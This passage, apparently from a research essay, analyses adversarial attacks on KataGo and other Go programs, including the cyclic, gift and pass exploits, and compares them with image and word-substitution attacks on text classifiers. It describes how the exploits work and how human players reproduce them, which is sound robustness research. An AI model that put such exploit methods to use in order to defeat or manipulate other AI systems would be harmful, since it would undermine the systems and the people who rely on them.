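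Evidence from Ju and colleagues suggests, however, that self-play is not essential to the error. Their convolutional network learned from human games and still lost to the attack 70.44% of the time. The network was small, so some of those losses may have come from general weakness, but its predictions show the same confident error about who owned the ring. Rings are rare in human games too, so both kinds of training provide few examples of them. Self-play then explains why rings stay rare in KataGo's training games even though an opponent could profit from the mistake.

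Both the transformer and the small convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues trained for comparison became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger. This would be expected if training teaches a rule that works in ordinary games and the network comes to rely on it. Another possible reason is that stronger programs stop making unnecessary defensive moves that happened to protect them. Wang and colleagues' expert noticed that an early KataGo network often escaped capture by making safe defensive moves when it was far ahead, whether or not it needed them. The expert compared this with human beginners, who defend because they can't tell where the danger is.

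Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a varied population of opponents, or aiming directly for unexploitable play, might help find and remove such mistakes. They did not test these methods on Go. Training a strong program this way, on the same kind of network, would show how much of the problem comes from training only through self-play.

### Why KataGo gives away two stones

The gift attack involves no ring, but Wu's explanation for it also depends on something that rarely matters, the superko rule that blocks KataGo's recapture. Go has several versions of this rule, and in nearly every position the choice of version doesn't change the best move or the likely winner.

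Wu changed the superko rule in the network's input for positions from the attack, and the predictions stayed the same even though the rule decided the outcome. Another input marks moves forbidden by superko, but only for the current board. When KataGo offers the stones, the forbidden recapture is still two moves away, so the network would have to predict the ban.

The shape is common in ordinary games, where the moves usually occur in a different order and the exchange does no harm. Wu's best guess is that the network has learned from those games that the shape is harmless and overgeneralizes. He found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the gift positions.

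This mistake is shallower than the misjudgment of ring-shaped groups. The policy and value heads both miss something only two or three moves ahead, which is why, according to Wu, extra search corrects it more easily.

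## What counts as a small change on a Go board?

The limit ε on an image attack restricts the attacker, and it also lets researchers assume that an altered picture keeps the label of the original. A computer can then count any change in the output as an error. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call this "label propagation" in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They add that the researchers behind the panda example intended small changes as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate.

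The size of a change is only a rough guide to whether it alters the correct label. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel hardly alters its appearance, but it can change many pixel values a great deal. Gilmer and colleagues also tested a classifier of handwritten digits that was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they altered only the background, the digits were still easy to read, but the classifier had no resistance to the attack. The altered pictures were valid tests because their correct labels stayed the same, even though a limit loose enough to allow these changes would also have let an attacker turn one digit into another.

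Go has no equivalent of ε, which researchers can halve if they worry it is too large. Each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, so the smallest change adds, removes or recolours a whole stone, and anyone can see it. Some one-stone changes barely matter, such as the edits that Wang and colleagues used to open a ring. Others decide the game, such as filling the last liberty of a twenty-stone ring, which shifts the score by about 40 points. Even on an empty board, the right to place the first stone is worth several points.

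The right answer is also harder to find for a Go position than for an image. Almost anyone can tell whether a clear photograph shows a panda, but for most Go positions nobody knows who would win with perfect play. The best available evaluation usually comes from a program much like the one under attack.

### Adding stones that make no difference

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for changes that people can see but that don't affect the game. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two "meaningless" stones, which help their owner no more than a pass would. Either one player adds a stone and the other passes, or each player adds one, so the same player is to move as before.

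The researchers used an examiner to decide which stones were meaningless. This was KataGo's 40-block network with 800 visits per move. If V(s) is the examiner's estimate of the winning chances of the player to move in position s, the altered position s′ counted as equivalent when

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1

Each added stone also had to pass a similar test on its own and lie inside one player's territory, where people can most easily see that it achieves nothing. The altered position might fool the examiner too, so the researchers made the examiner consider the best move from the original position. They could then use KataGo as the examiner even when it was also the target.

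They counted two kinds of failure. In a value attack, the target program's estimate of the winning chances is close to the examiner's before the change and wrong by at least 0.5 afterwards. In a policy attack, the target picks a sound move before the change but afterwards picks one that lowers its winning chances by at least 0.5.

An average game offered about 600,000 altered positions to try, far too many for the slow examiner. The researchers therefore used a shortcut. If the target's estimate v(s′) is wrong by at least 0.5, and the examiner's own estimate has moved by at most 0.1, then

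|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

V(s) is already known, so this check needs only one quick run of the target. It ruled out more than 99% of the candidates.

The researchers attacked four programs on 99 games, some played by humans and some by programs. With up to two added stones, KataGo's network without search misjudged the winning chances in every game and chose a losing move in 92% of them. The other three programs did no better on moves, with failures in 96% or 97% of games. The researchers then gave KataGo some search, using 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself:

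| KataGo's visits per move | Games with a successful value attack | Games with a successful policy attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

These percentages make KataGo look more fragile than it is, because one bad position in a game counts as a success for the attack. Policy attacks on KataGo's network tested it on an average of about 128,000 positions per game, and nearly all of the altered positions did no harm. Fifty visits is also very little search, whereas the cyclic attack still works at 4,096 visits and far more.

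Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90, and accepted the other 10 after longer thought and discussion. When shown the better move, they could confirm every mistake by a network without search, but only 70% of those by programs with search, whose mistakes tended to be subtler. The evidence that the label has stayed the same therefore comes mainly from a strong program, with people checking a sample.

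A stone can be meaningless on the board and still mislead a network that also takes recent moves as input. The location of the opponent's last move is a useful clue in ordinary games because that move often calls for a reply nearby. Lan and colleagues found that many policy attacks worked because the programs relied too heavily on this clue. When they averaged the network's output for the real order of moves with its output for a reshuffled order, the attacks' success rate against the network without search fell from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with two. The clue is close to what the non-robust-features account describes, since it helps in ordinary games but misleads when an attacker controls it. However, most of the two-stone attacks still worked after the correction.

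Wang and colleagues object that the altered history is unrealistic. The added stones could appear only if the program under attack had just passed or wasted a move, which it would not have chosen to do. They add that an attacker who could dictate the program's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

Lan and colleagues think a program that has truly learned Go should be able to play sensibly from any legal position, as a person can, so to them it doesn't matter how the position arose. The objection does show that these failures are not yet a way to beat KataGo, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not steer a program into the positions they found. Their experiment is the closest Go equivalent of the panda, because it starts from a position the program evaluates correctly and changes it without changing the correct evaluation.

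### Attacks made of ordinary moves

An adversarial policy can change the board only by playing moves. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) introduced this threat model because attackers can rarely alter another system's inputs directly. For example, a pedestrian can affect what a self-driving car's camera sees by moving, but can't add noise to chosen pixels.

The researchers tested the idea on simulated robots. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It fell to the ground, lay in contorted positions, and won 86% of the time. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against it, so the blocker had been winning by affecting what the runner saw rather than by getting in the way. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than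 1% of games, so an unfamiliar sight alone was not enough to defeat the runner.

Wang and colleagues applied this threat model to Go. KataGo chooses all its own moves, so their objection to altered histories does not apply. But the two players build the ring during the game, so there is no original position to compare with the final one, as there is with an altered photograph of a panda.

Image researchers use the term "unrestricted adversarial examples" for attacks that need not stay close to an original. Gilmer and colleagues describe some attackers who may make only undetectable changes, others who may change anything that leaves the content intact, and others who may build any input from scratch. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need undetectable changes and found no convincing case. For example, someone who wants to unlock a stolen phone doesn't care whether the picture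 shown to its camera looks natural.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest for such attacks. A classifier has to label pictures of birds and bicycles, and may decline to answer when it is unsure. An attacker can submit any picture, and wins if the classifier confidently mislabels it. Since there is no labelled original nearby, human judges supply the right label, and the picture counts only if they all agree.

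Adam Gleave, who worked on both the robots and KataGo, has linked adversarial policies to this research. The robot paper cites Gilmer and colleagues' argument that attackers need not restrict themselves to small changes. In his 2023 slides, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Gleave presents the bird-or-bicycle contest after the panda and just before adversarial policies. He also quotes Ian Goodfellow's definition of adversarial examples, which covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, however far it is from ordinary data. The ring positions fit that definition.

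The comparison with the contest is less exact in two ways. A Go adversary has less freedom than someone who can submit any picture, because KataGo chooses half the moves and has to help build the position that defeats it. The right answer also comes from a different source. The final score shows who won the game but not when the loser went wrong, so Wang and colleagues needed an expert to go through the game and find KataGo's last chance to save its ring.

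Some researchers now use the term "unrestricted" more narrowly. *SCOOTER* (2025) requires the attacker to derive the altered image from a reference image, which excludes inputs built from scratch. The cyclic attack would not produce unrestricted adversarial examples by that definition, but a version of Lan and colleagues' attack might fit it better.

### Robustness without a distance

A robust image classifier gives correct answers under every change within ε. Tseng and colleagues wanted to build a robust Go program and had to define robustness without an ε. They settled on three definitions, which they also intend for other AI systems.

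A program is human-robust if a person could not reliably rescue it from its mistakes. Suppose an all-knowing observer can pause the program at any point and ask a person of ordinary skill to decide instead. The program is not human-robust if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. In Go, the clearest case is a win instead of a loss. The improvement must be consistent to exclude lucky guesses, and intentional to exclude cases such as a beginner who wastes moves capturing dead stones and happens to stop an attack that depended on them.

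KataGo fails this test even if the person is an amateur. Tseng and colleagues report that amateurs can almost always defend against their attacks. In the cyclic attacks, the adversary's group inside the ring has few liberties and cannot escape, so a person only has to capture it before the adversary captures the ring. Against the gift attack, a person can just keep the two stones.

Tseng and colleagues think an image classifier that fails under small changes probably also fails the test of human robustness, because such changes seem to have little effect on people. They note that researchers are still investigating whether that is true. If it is, the test covers both the panda and the ring without measuring any distance. However, someone has to judge what a person would have done in each case, and a mistake that people would also make does not count, however easily an attacker could exploit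 it.

A program's training-compute robustness is the smallest amount of computation needed to train an adversary that wins at least a fraction 1 − p of its games against the program, using no more computation per move than the program does. When p is 0.5, this amount can't be higher than the computation used to train the program, because a copy of the program would win half the games. The cyclic adversary won about 97% of its games against KataGo after training with roughly a tenth of KataGo's compute. For p = 0.03, KataGo's robustness is therefore at most about a tenth of its own training compute. It could be much lower, since nobody can try every way of training an adversary.

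The third definition, inference-compute robustness, concerns how quickly a program improves against an adversary as the program's computation per move increases. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the program improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against the adversary, the program has a weakness that more search can't easily correct.

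All three definitions describe a whole program, whereas the 2019 account describes features inside one. A program could fail all three because it relies on a useful but brittle pattern, or because it has a plain defect, so showing that KataGo isn't robust in these senses does not establish which explanation is right.

### Text is discrete too

Language models and text classifiers also receive discrete inputs. Attackers can't change a word by 1%, so they replace words with synonyms. Lan and colleagues give the example of changing "This movie had terrible acting" to "This movie had awful acting". Readers can see the difference, but the review is just as negative.

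*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) states the usual perturbation set precisely. A language system represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings. For each word wᵢ in a text x, the set S(wᵢ) contains the k nearest words within a fixed distance. The attacker may replace any number of words:

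S_adv(x) = {w′₁, w′₂, …, w′_N : each w′ᵢ is wᵢ or a word in S(wᵢ)}

A classifier is robust on x if it gives the correct label y for every text in this set. The set is finite but can be enormous. If each word in a 20-word sentence had eight synonyms, there would be 9²⁰ versions, or about 12 billion billion.

Changes in this set must keep a text's meaning similar, just as changes to pictures must be invisible. Words with similar embeddings can still differ in meaning, so researchers also ask people to check. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), human studies found that altered texts were readable, grammatical and close in meaning to the originals. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), independent judges checked whether word changes had altered a text's sentiment. People had made some of the changes by hand, with immediate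 feedback from the model, and programs had made the others.

A network can take discrete inputs and still compute with continuous values. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) explains that the embedding layer turns words into continuous values before the classifier uses them. A Go network likewise turns stones into continuous activations. The panda attack could follow the loss smoothly from one input to the next, but an attacker with discrete inputs has to search among separate options. This makes attacks slower to find, but the network can still rely on brittle patterns.

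Researchers have applied the 2019 account to text. *Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Perspective for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) describes how to train a classifier to separate robust features from non-robust ones and discard the non-robust ones. The method outperformed others on text classification and on entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. This is weaker evidence than a relabelling experiment, because it doesn't directly show that the attacks carry useful information, but it shows that the distinction between robust and non-robust features can be used when inputs are discrete.

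The definitions by Ilyas and colleagues also allow discrete changes. People choose the perturbation set, which could contain synonym swaps or meaningless stones. But the definitions assume that the label y stays fixed while the attacker changes x.

The cyclic attack breaks that assumption. In the panda example, the output changes although the correct answer stays the same. In the cyclic attack, KataGo really is winning until it misses its last chance to save the ring, and its estimate hardly changes when the position becomes lost. A researcher who counted only changes in the output as errors would miss this failure. The one-stone edits that open a ring do follow the image pattern, but only because experts chose them to leave the game almost unchanged.

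An attack can change the correct label even when the inputs are continuous. It could do so in the artificial task that Stevinson and colleagues used to study superposition, but there the new label could be found by simple addition. Go has no such formula, so each new position has to be evaluated again, using a strong program, an expert or the rest of the game, before anyone can say that KataGo got it wrong. This makes changing labels a more serious obstacle to applying the account than the discrete board, which makes the attacker's search harder.

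## Does the Go failure meet the definition of a non-robust feature?

The Go failure meets the definition only if the definition is read so loosely that almost any exploitable mistake would meet it too. Ilyas and colleagues wrote their definitions for inputs that keep the same label under attack. In Go, any move can change who is winning, so that condition doesn't hold. The translation to Go below is an original proposal, not taken from their paper or from the research on Go exploits.

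### Rewriting the definition for a game

In place of the fixed label y, let y*(s) be the right answer in position s. When the question is who is winning, y*(s) is +1 if the victim would win from s with perfect play on both sides, and −1 if it would lose. Draws are impossible because Wang and colleagues used a komi of 6.5. When the question is whether a group is safe, y*(s) is +1 if its owner can still save it and −1 if not.

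In place of Δ(x), let R(x) be the set of positions that the adversary can bring about from x by legal moves, while the victim chooses its own replies. A feature f is still any function from a board position to a number. Its usefulness is the average of y*(x) · f(x) over ordinary positions, and its robust usefulness is

E[min over s in R(x) of y*(s) · f(s)]

A network's judgement of whether a group is safe can be scored +1 for yes and −1 for no. If half of all groups are safe and the judgement is wrong in 1 position in 1,000, its usefulness is 0.999 − 0.001 = 0.998. If an adversary can force a wrong judgement from 95% of starting positions, its robust usefulness is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90. The judgement is therefore useful and non-robust by this definition.

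The 95% figure is close to the cyclic adversary's 95.7% win rate against patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. But those games all began on an empty board, whereas the definition averages over all kinds of ordinary positions. The win rate doesn't show how often the adversary could force a ring from move 150 of a normal game, when much of the board is already settled.

The product y*(s) · f(s) can turn negative because f changes sign, as in the panda example, where the image classifier is too sensitive to a change that doesn't matter. The original formula allows only this case. In a typical cyclic game, the product turns negative because y* changes sign and KataGo is not sensitive enough to that change.

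The choice of label also affects how early KataGo's error seems to begin. Wang and colleagues compared its win estimates with the final results, and in the games it lost, the estimates were unusually bad until 40 to 50 moves before the end. KataGo was therefore wrong from the opening onwards if the label is the final result, but for much of that time it was right about y*, because it could still have saved the ring.

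R(x) also differs from the Δ(x) used for images, which researchers fix before they look at any model. R(x) depends on the victim's own moves, because KataGo has to help build the ring. A second program could misjudge rings just as badly but make cautious defensive moves that kept rings from forming, and the same judgement would then count as robust.

### A definition that almost any mistake would meet

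The arithmetic in the example is easy to generalise. If a judgement is wrong in a fraction e of ordinary positions, and an adversary can force an error from a fraction r of starts, then

usefulness = 1 − 2e, and robust usefulness = 1 − 2r

The judgement is non-robust whenever r is above one half, however small e is. A judgement that fails in one position in a billion would still score −0.90 if an adversary could force that position 95% of the time. Neither formula includes the reason the judgement fails. The judgement might rest on a brittle pattern, or the program might contain a typo that affects one arrangement of stones.

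The same thing would happen with pictures if Δ(x) were wide enough. If the attacker could replace a photograph with any other photograph, every judgement that is wrong about at least one photograph in each class would score −1. The definition is useful for images because Δ(x) is small. An invisible change can't cause most mistakes, so finding a mistake that it can cause is informative.

A narrow set of allowed changes for Go gives the opposite answer. Suppose the attacker may alter one stone, and only in ways that leave every group's status unchanged. The edits that Wang and colleagues used to close or open a ring meet this condition. Where the ring is dead either way, closing it can turn a correct judgement into a wrong one while the right answer stays the same, just as in the panda example. But very few ordinary positions contain a ring that is one stone short of complete. If 1 position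 in 1,000 does, on top of the 1 in 1,000 that the network already gets wrong, robust usefulness falls only from 0.998 to 0.996, so the judgement is robust.

So the ring error counts as non-robust only if the adversary is allowed to play a hundred or more additional moves, and the definition excludes little when the adversary has that much freedom.

The definition does exclude some mistakes. Wang and colleagues built a position by hand in which Black has a simple winning strategy. Whenever White plays between two unconnected black groups, Black connects them, and otherwise Black connects any unconnected pair. Once all the groups are joined, Black can capture a large white group. KataGo, playing both sides, lost 40% of the games as Black, perhaps because one wrong reply in a long sequence loses the game. The position is unlike anything in a real game, so it probably lies outside R(x), and the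 mistake would then not make any feature non-robust. The definition covers only mistakes that an opponent can steer the program into. The adversary's win rate already shows that such mistakes exist, without any mention of features.

The definitions were also loose for images, as Goh pointed out, but the relabelling experiment made up for that. For Go, the argument has to rest on what the network computes or on a similar experiment.

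### A misleading pattern or a wrong sum?

When an attacker alters a picture of a dog so that a classifier calls it a cat, the altered picture contains a faint texture typical of cats in ordinary photographs. The network measures this texture correctly but misclassifies the picture because the texture no longer matches the animal.

If Wu's counting hypothesis is right, the adversary creates a position in which KataGo miscounts liberties, rather than one that contains misleading evidence of safety. For example, if a ring has three liberties left and the network's running count has gone round it twice, the formula given earlier gives a stone with no liberties of its own a total of 0 + 2 × 2 × 3 = 12, which matches no quantity on the board. The ring should lose a race against a group with six liberties, but a network relying on this total would predict that the ring wins easily.

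One reply is that a feature, as Ilyas and colleagues define it, can't be wrong. It is just a function, and whatever number the network computes is the correct value of that function. Wu's comments in the 2023 online discussion help to make this concrete. He described two "simple" abstractions that a network might learn for liberties:

- The first is the size of the set of empty points next to the group.
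- The second starts at one stone and adds up the empty points beside it. It then does the same for each neighbouring stone of the same colour, and for their neighbours in turn, without stepping straight back. A correction allows for empty points that the group touches from several sides.

Both rules give the same number for a group without a large loop, but the second keeps adding when the group forms a ring. Wu considers the first more elegant mathematically but the second simpler to carry out, because it needs no record of which points it has already visited. The two rules rarely give different numbers in ordinary games, so a slight difference in how easy they are to learn could determine which one the network adopts. Wu offered this as a hypothesis without direct evidence.

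Described this way, the miscount is a specific function that predicts the fate of groups extremely well in ordinary play but fails on a shape that an adversary can build. This makes it a much better candidate for a non-robust feature than "KataGo's judgement that it is winning", which would meet the definition no matter what caused the error.

The reply succeeds as a matter of definition, but the miscount contributes something very different from the brittle patterns in images. Those patterns raise accuracy on ordinary pictures, which is why training favours them, whereas the miscount is slightly less accurate than the true count. If rings occur in 1 position in 1,000, the true count would be more useful by about 0.002. Under the simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider, only usefulness matters, so training should favour the true count by a small margin. Wu's explanation of why training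 favours the miscount instead depends on how hard each rule is to compute, which the 2019 formulas don't include.

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go involves no fundamental trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy. The rules determine the right answer in every position, so a program could in principle be both strong and impossible to exploit. Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, devised an artificial task in which no classifier could do well on both unaltered and attacked inputs.

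The miscount therefore resembles both bugs and useful features, which Engstrom and colleagues treat as distinct. It helps on ordinary inputs, as a non-robust feature does. But repairing it would be like fixing a bug, because a network that counted correctly would lose nothing by giving up the old rule.

### Shortcuts and missing features

The miscount fits better under a broader idea, shortcut learning. Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularised the term in 2020 for decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. A typical example is a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them and fails when the cow is on a beach. A counting method that works for every group without a loop is such a shortcut, and it was easier to learn than the full method.

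Shortcuts and non-robust features overlap as ideas. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* presents the 2019 account in similar terms, tracing adversarial examples to networks' "predisposition for learning the most simplistic input features". But the definition of a shortcut involves no attacker or perturbation set, so it avoids the problem of how large to make R(x). Calling the Go failure a shortcut also predicts less. It implies that KataGo will fail on some unusual positions, but not that the attacker's changes carry information about ordinary ones, which is the distinctive claim of the 2019 account.

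Tseng and colleagues write that Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes)" that amateurs easily learn. On this view, the network lacks a feature rather than relying on a brittle one, which changes the remedy. Adversarial training, as Ilyas and colleagues describe it, reduces the weight that a model gives to its brittle features. But a Go program can't simply give less weight to liberties, because it needs them in every fight. It has to learn an additional feature, such as a signal that a group closes on itself, to identify the cases where its usual liberty count fails.

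A network could have both faults, since a count that fails on loops does damage only if nothing else in the network corrects for loops. The channels in layer 26 that react when the ring opens don't show whether KataGo has a loop detector. Channels in a network without one would react too, because opening the ring would change the network's count and then its whole evaluation.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training a linear model to predict particular quantities from each layer's activations. If the model could distinguish closed rings from open ones in early layers, among positions with the same status and score, then the network would not lack a representation of cyclic shapes. If the model could predict a liberty total that grew from layer to layer as the count went around the ring, that would directly support Wu's hypothesis.

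Another test could use a network without KataGo's ready-made liberty counts. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), the KataGo paper, describes a training run that left out all the specially computed inputs and kept only the stones, the recent moves and the rules. Those inputs noticeably sped up learning but accounted for only a small part of KataGo's advantage over earlier programs. A network trained without them has to count liberties itself. If faulty counting causes the ring error, this network should misjudge rings more often than an equally strong network that has the inputs, particularly when capture is only a move or two away.

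### What goes wrong in each attack

All three Go exploits meet the translated definition, which again suggests that the definition doesn't rule out much. The table applies the formula 1 − 2r to each exploit, assuming that every win involved a forced misjudgement.

| Attack | KataGo's search | Adversary's win rate | Implied robust usefulness | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | None | 99.9% | −1.00 | A usual sign of victory misleads on a strange board |
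| Gift | 512 visits | 91% | −0.82 | A familiar shape misleads, and a rule has no effect |
| Cyclic | 4,096 visits | 95.7% | −0.91 | A calculation fails on loops |

In the pass attack, a few enemy stones stand in a large area that KataGo surrounds. In ordinary games, this is strong evidence that KataGo owns the area, because it can capture the stones later if it has to. This evidence is misleading only if the game ends immediately. After its last move, KataGo predicted a huge win when it was one pass away from losing by an average of 86.26 points. In the games Wang and colleagues sampled, it won only the three in which it didn't pass.

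The information needed to avoid this was available. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, KataGo's inputs include the scoring rules and pass-alive regions, where stones would survive even if their owner stopped answering. The adversary's value head learned to predict the final score with a typical error of about two points, while KataGo's error was over 220 points.

Wang and colleagues wrote several crude attacks by hand to check whether the pass adversary depended on a subtle arrangement of stones, as an image attack depends on its exact pattern of static. One of them played random legal moves as near to the edge of the board as it could, and won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search. When the crude attacks won, it was usually only because of komi, and they almost never won as Black. The trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points.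 An older KataGo network, from about a quarter of the way through training, lost every game to both the edge attack and an opponent that chose its moves entirely at random.

Training therefore made the pass attack more reliable, but the weakness doesn't depend on a delicate pattern. This favours Wang and colleagues' conjecture that KataGo had rarely encountered such boards. A misleading cue is still part of the explanation, though a fairly weak part, because nobody has shown which features of the board produce the confident estimate.

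The gift attack is closer to the image case. KataGo correctly recognises a shape that is harmless in ordinary games, but the adversary creates a position where it is harmful. If Wu's reading is right, the shape is a useful pattern whose meaning an attacker can reverse. But the reversal depends on the superko rule, which has no effect on the network's predictions here. In the terms that Tseng and colleagues use for rings, the network is missing a feature that connects the rule with the shape. With that feature, it could keep the useful pattern and add the exception.

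The cyclic attack is the strongest candidate for a failure caused by a wrong calculation, because opening the loop can remove the error. However, nobody has observed the suspected repeated count inside the network.

### A relabelling experiment for Go

The most direct way to test the account would be to repeat the relabelling experiment with Go positions. The meaningless stones that Lan and colleagues added to recorded games offer a starting point, because they leave the right answer unchanged:

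1. Take positions from ordinary games and use a deep search to establish who is winning.
2. Add one or two meaningless stones so that KataGo's network, without search, names the wrong winner.
3. Store the altered position with that wrong winner as its label.
4. Train a new network on the stored positions alone.
5. Test it on unaltered positions from other games, with the right winner as the label.

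Guessing scores 50% because there are two possible answers. Every training label is the opposite of the truth, as in the fixed-rule version of the image experiment. A network that learned from the general state of the board would therefore learn to predict the loser as the winner and score below 50%. A score above 50% would suggest that the added stones carried information that helps in ordinary games.

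Such a result would show that Go networks have non-robust features, but not that rings exploit them. Showing that would require the stored positions to contain rings that KataGo misjudges, which raises two difficulties.

The more serious one is that labels copied from a network also pass on other things the network has learned. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data. He then kept the 18,768 training pictures that it got wrong, left them unaltered, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new classifier trained only on these pictures scored 49.7% on the real test. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the first classifier might call a horse on a green background a frog, and the second would then learn that green goes with frogs, which is often true.

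This problem would be especially severe for ring positions. The adversary gives up most of the board to set up the ring, so the ring's owner usually controls far more territory, and KataGo wrongly labels that player as winning. A new network could learn from such labels that the side with more territory wins. That rule works very well in ordinary games, so the network could score well without learning anything from the ring.

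A control could measure this leak. Researchers would take each position with a dead ring, change one stone to open the ring while keeping the group dead, and keep the same wrong label. They would train one network on the closed rings and another on the open ones. If both did equally well on ordinary positions, the first network would have learned nothing from the loop itself. The result would support the account only if the network trained on closed rings did better.

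The other difficulty is that the errors all favour the ring's owner. An image attack can make a network assign a dog image to any class, so the labels can be random or follow a rule. KataGo's ring error always overestimates the ring's safety. Swapping the colours would balance the wins for Black and White, but a network could still fit every label by learning that whoever has the ring wins. Researchers would need errors in the opposite direction too. Rings with real eyes that look false might supply some, if KataGo wrongly treats those groups as dead.

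A failure to learn would also be ambiguous. It might suggest that the ring error is a bug, because new classifiers learned nothing useful from the attacks that Nakkiran designed to exploit bugs. It might also result from training only on positions that contain rings, since *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* notes that altered inputs may not draw on a wide enough range of features for a new model to generalise well. It would be fairer to test the new network on whether single groups are safe in ordinary capturing races than on who is winning the whole game. If the network had learned Wu's second rule from the false labels, it should do well on those races, because the rule is right wherever there is no loop.

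No published run of this experiment on Go is easy to find, but some related work uses Atari video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) describes a disturbance computed from a program trained in the ordinary way on Crazy Climber. Adding it to the screen images given to a program adversarially trained on Pong cut that program's performance by 65.9%. The paper concludes that the two programs share non-robust features. The result shows that they share a sensitivity, but because the experiment didn't involve relabelling, it doesn't show that the patterns help either program to play.

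Some indirect evidence also suggests that the ring error is more than a quirk of particular weights. In the image experiments, attacks that exploited bugs usually stopped working after small flips, crops and rotations, while ordinary attacks survived them. When KataGo plays without search, it averages its move probabilities over the rotations and reflections of the board by default, and the cyclic adversary won all 1,048 of its games against patched KataGo in that mode. An error that depended on one exact arrangement of stones would probably have averaged out. However, either a faulty way of counting or a pattern that KataGo had learned from its games would survive any rotation.

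## Why can people carry out the Go exploit by hand, and does that set it apart?

People can carry out the cyclic attack because it follows a plan that a Go player can learn and adapt during a game. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers who attacked KataGo, learned it by studying the trained adversary's game records. Wang and colleagues report that Pelrine, playing without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo and the strongest program then available on the KGS server. With so few games, the result is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 68% to nearly 100%, but even top professionals almost never beat such programs.

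Pelrine also won after giving JBXKata005 head starts of three, five and finally nine stones. Wang and colleagues say that a professional with nine extra stones would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. Shin Jin-seo beat a newer KataGo by good play in 2026, but he received a two-stone head start.

Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero while they were using 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since repeated the attack against both programs and against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Pelrine did not need the programs' weights or their networks' outputs, so someone could learn the attack on a free program and use it on a closed one.

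However, Wang and colleagues' adversary, not a human player, discovered the attack. Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but the researchers know of nobody who exploited this weakness before the adversary did.

### What a person has to know

A person follows the same broad plan as the trained adversary, getting the program to surround a small group and then surrounding the resulting ring. The person must also make the capture certain before the program detects the danger, and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

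In the game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 36. By move 95, KataGo's best move was to fill the missing part of the ring, so good play helped build the trap. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

The exploit was harder to set up in the nine-stone game because the program's stones surrounded the inner group from the start. Pelrine's encirclement at move 141 had many defects, and the program could easily have saved its ring or captured important stones, but it did neither and resigned at move 227.

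To play this way, a person needs ordinary Go skill and needs to know that the program will treat a large ring as safe until it is too late. They don't need to know why. Pelrine's method would work equally well whether or not Wu is right that the network counts liberties repeatedly around the loop.

Wu has watched both the trained adversary and human exploiters, and has described in online discussion how they differ. The adversary seems to have memorised KataGo's habits. It leaves openings that would ruin its attack but that KataGo is unlikely to use. Even after reaching a won position, it often blunders the win away several times before capturing the ring. KataGo rarely punishes these mistakes, so the adversary never learns to avoid them.

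Human exploiters usually close off every escape once they are winning. They are less reliable at building the ring beforehand because, unlike the trained adversary, they have not practised against one program for millions of moves. As they improve, they tend to choose moves that would work against any opponent that misjudges the danger. Wu thinks this style carries over better to other programs, which misjudge it in the same way but choose differently among nearly equal moves. The trained adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero.

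### Human attacks on the defended programs

Pelrine also tried to copy the attacks that later adversaries used against programs built to resist the original attack, and Tseng and colleagues report the results. The KataGo network in the table is the December 2023 version that lost to the gift adversary.

| Attack | Program | Visits per move | Result for Pelrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | KataGo | 1 | Won without great difficulty |
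| Gift | KataGo | 256 and 512 | Several attempts, all failed |
| Ring with an intricate inner shape | KataGo | 512 | Won after more than 20 attempts |
| Very large ring | KataGo | 4,096 | Won on the third attempt |
| Ring | Transformer | 65,536 | Won; the easiest of these attacks |

In the gift attack, it was simple to make KataGo give away stones but hard to keep its lead small enough for the gift to change the result. At higher visit counts, the attack needs balance across the whole board, which the trained adversary can manage more precisely than a person.

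The intricate ring attack often failed even when Pelrine reproduced its visible shapes. In the game where it worked, the move that finally threatened the ring was also natural for another reason, which may have made KataGo less likely to examine the danger. The trained adversary doesn't seem to use this trick. Tseng and colleagues suggest that it either exploits subtle blind spots, which are easier to find with access to the network's outputs, or uses some element of strategy they missed. So after the extra training, a person could still exploit the weakness but no longer fully understood it.

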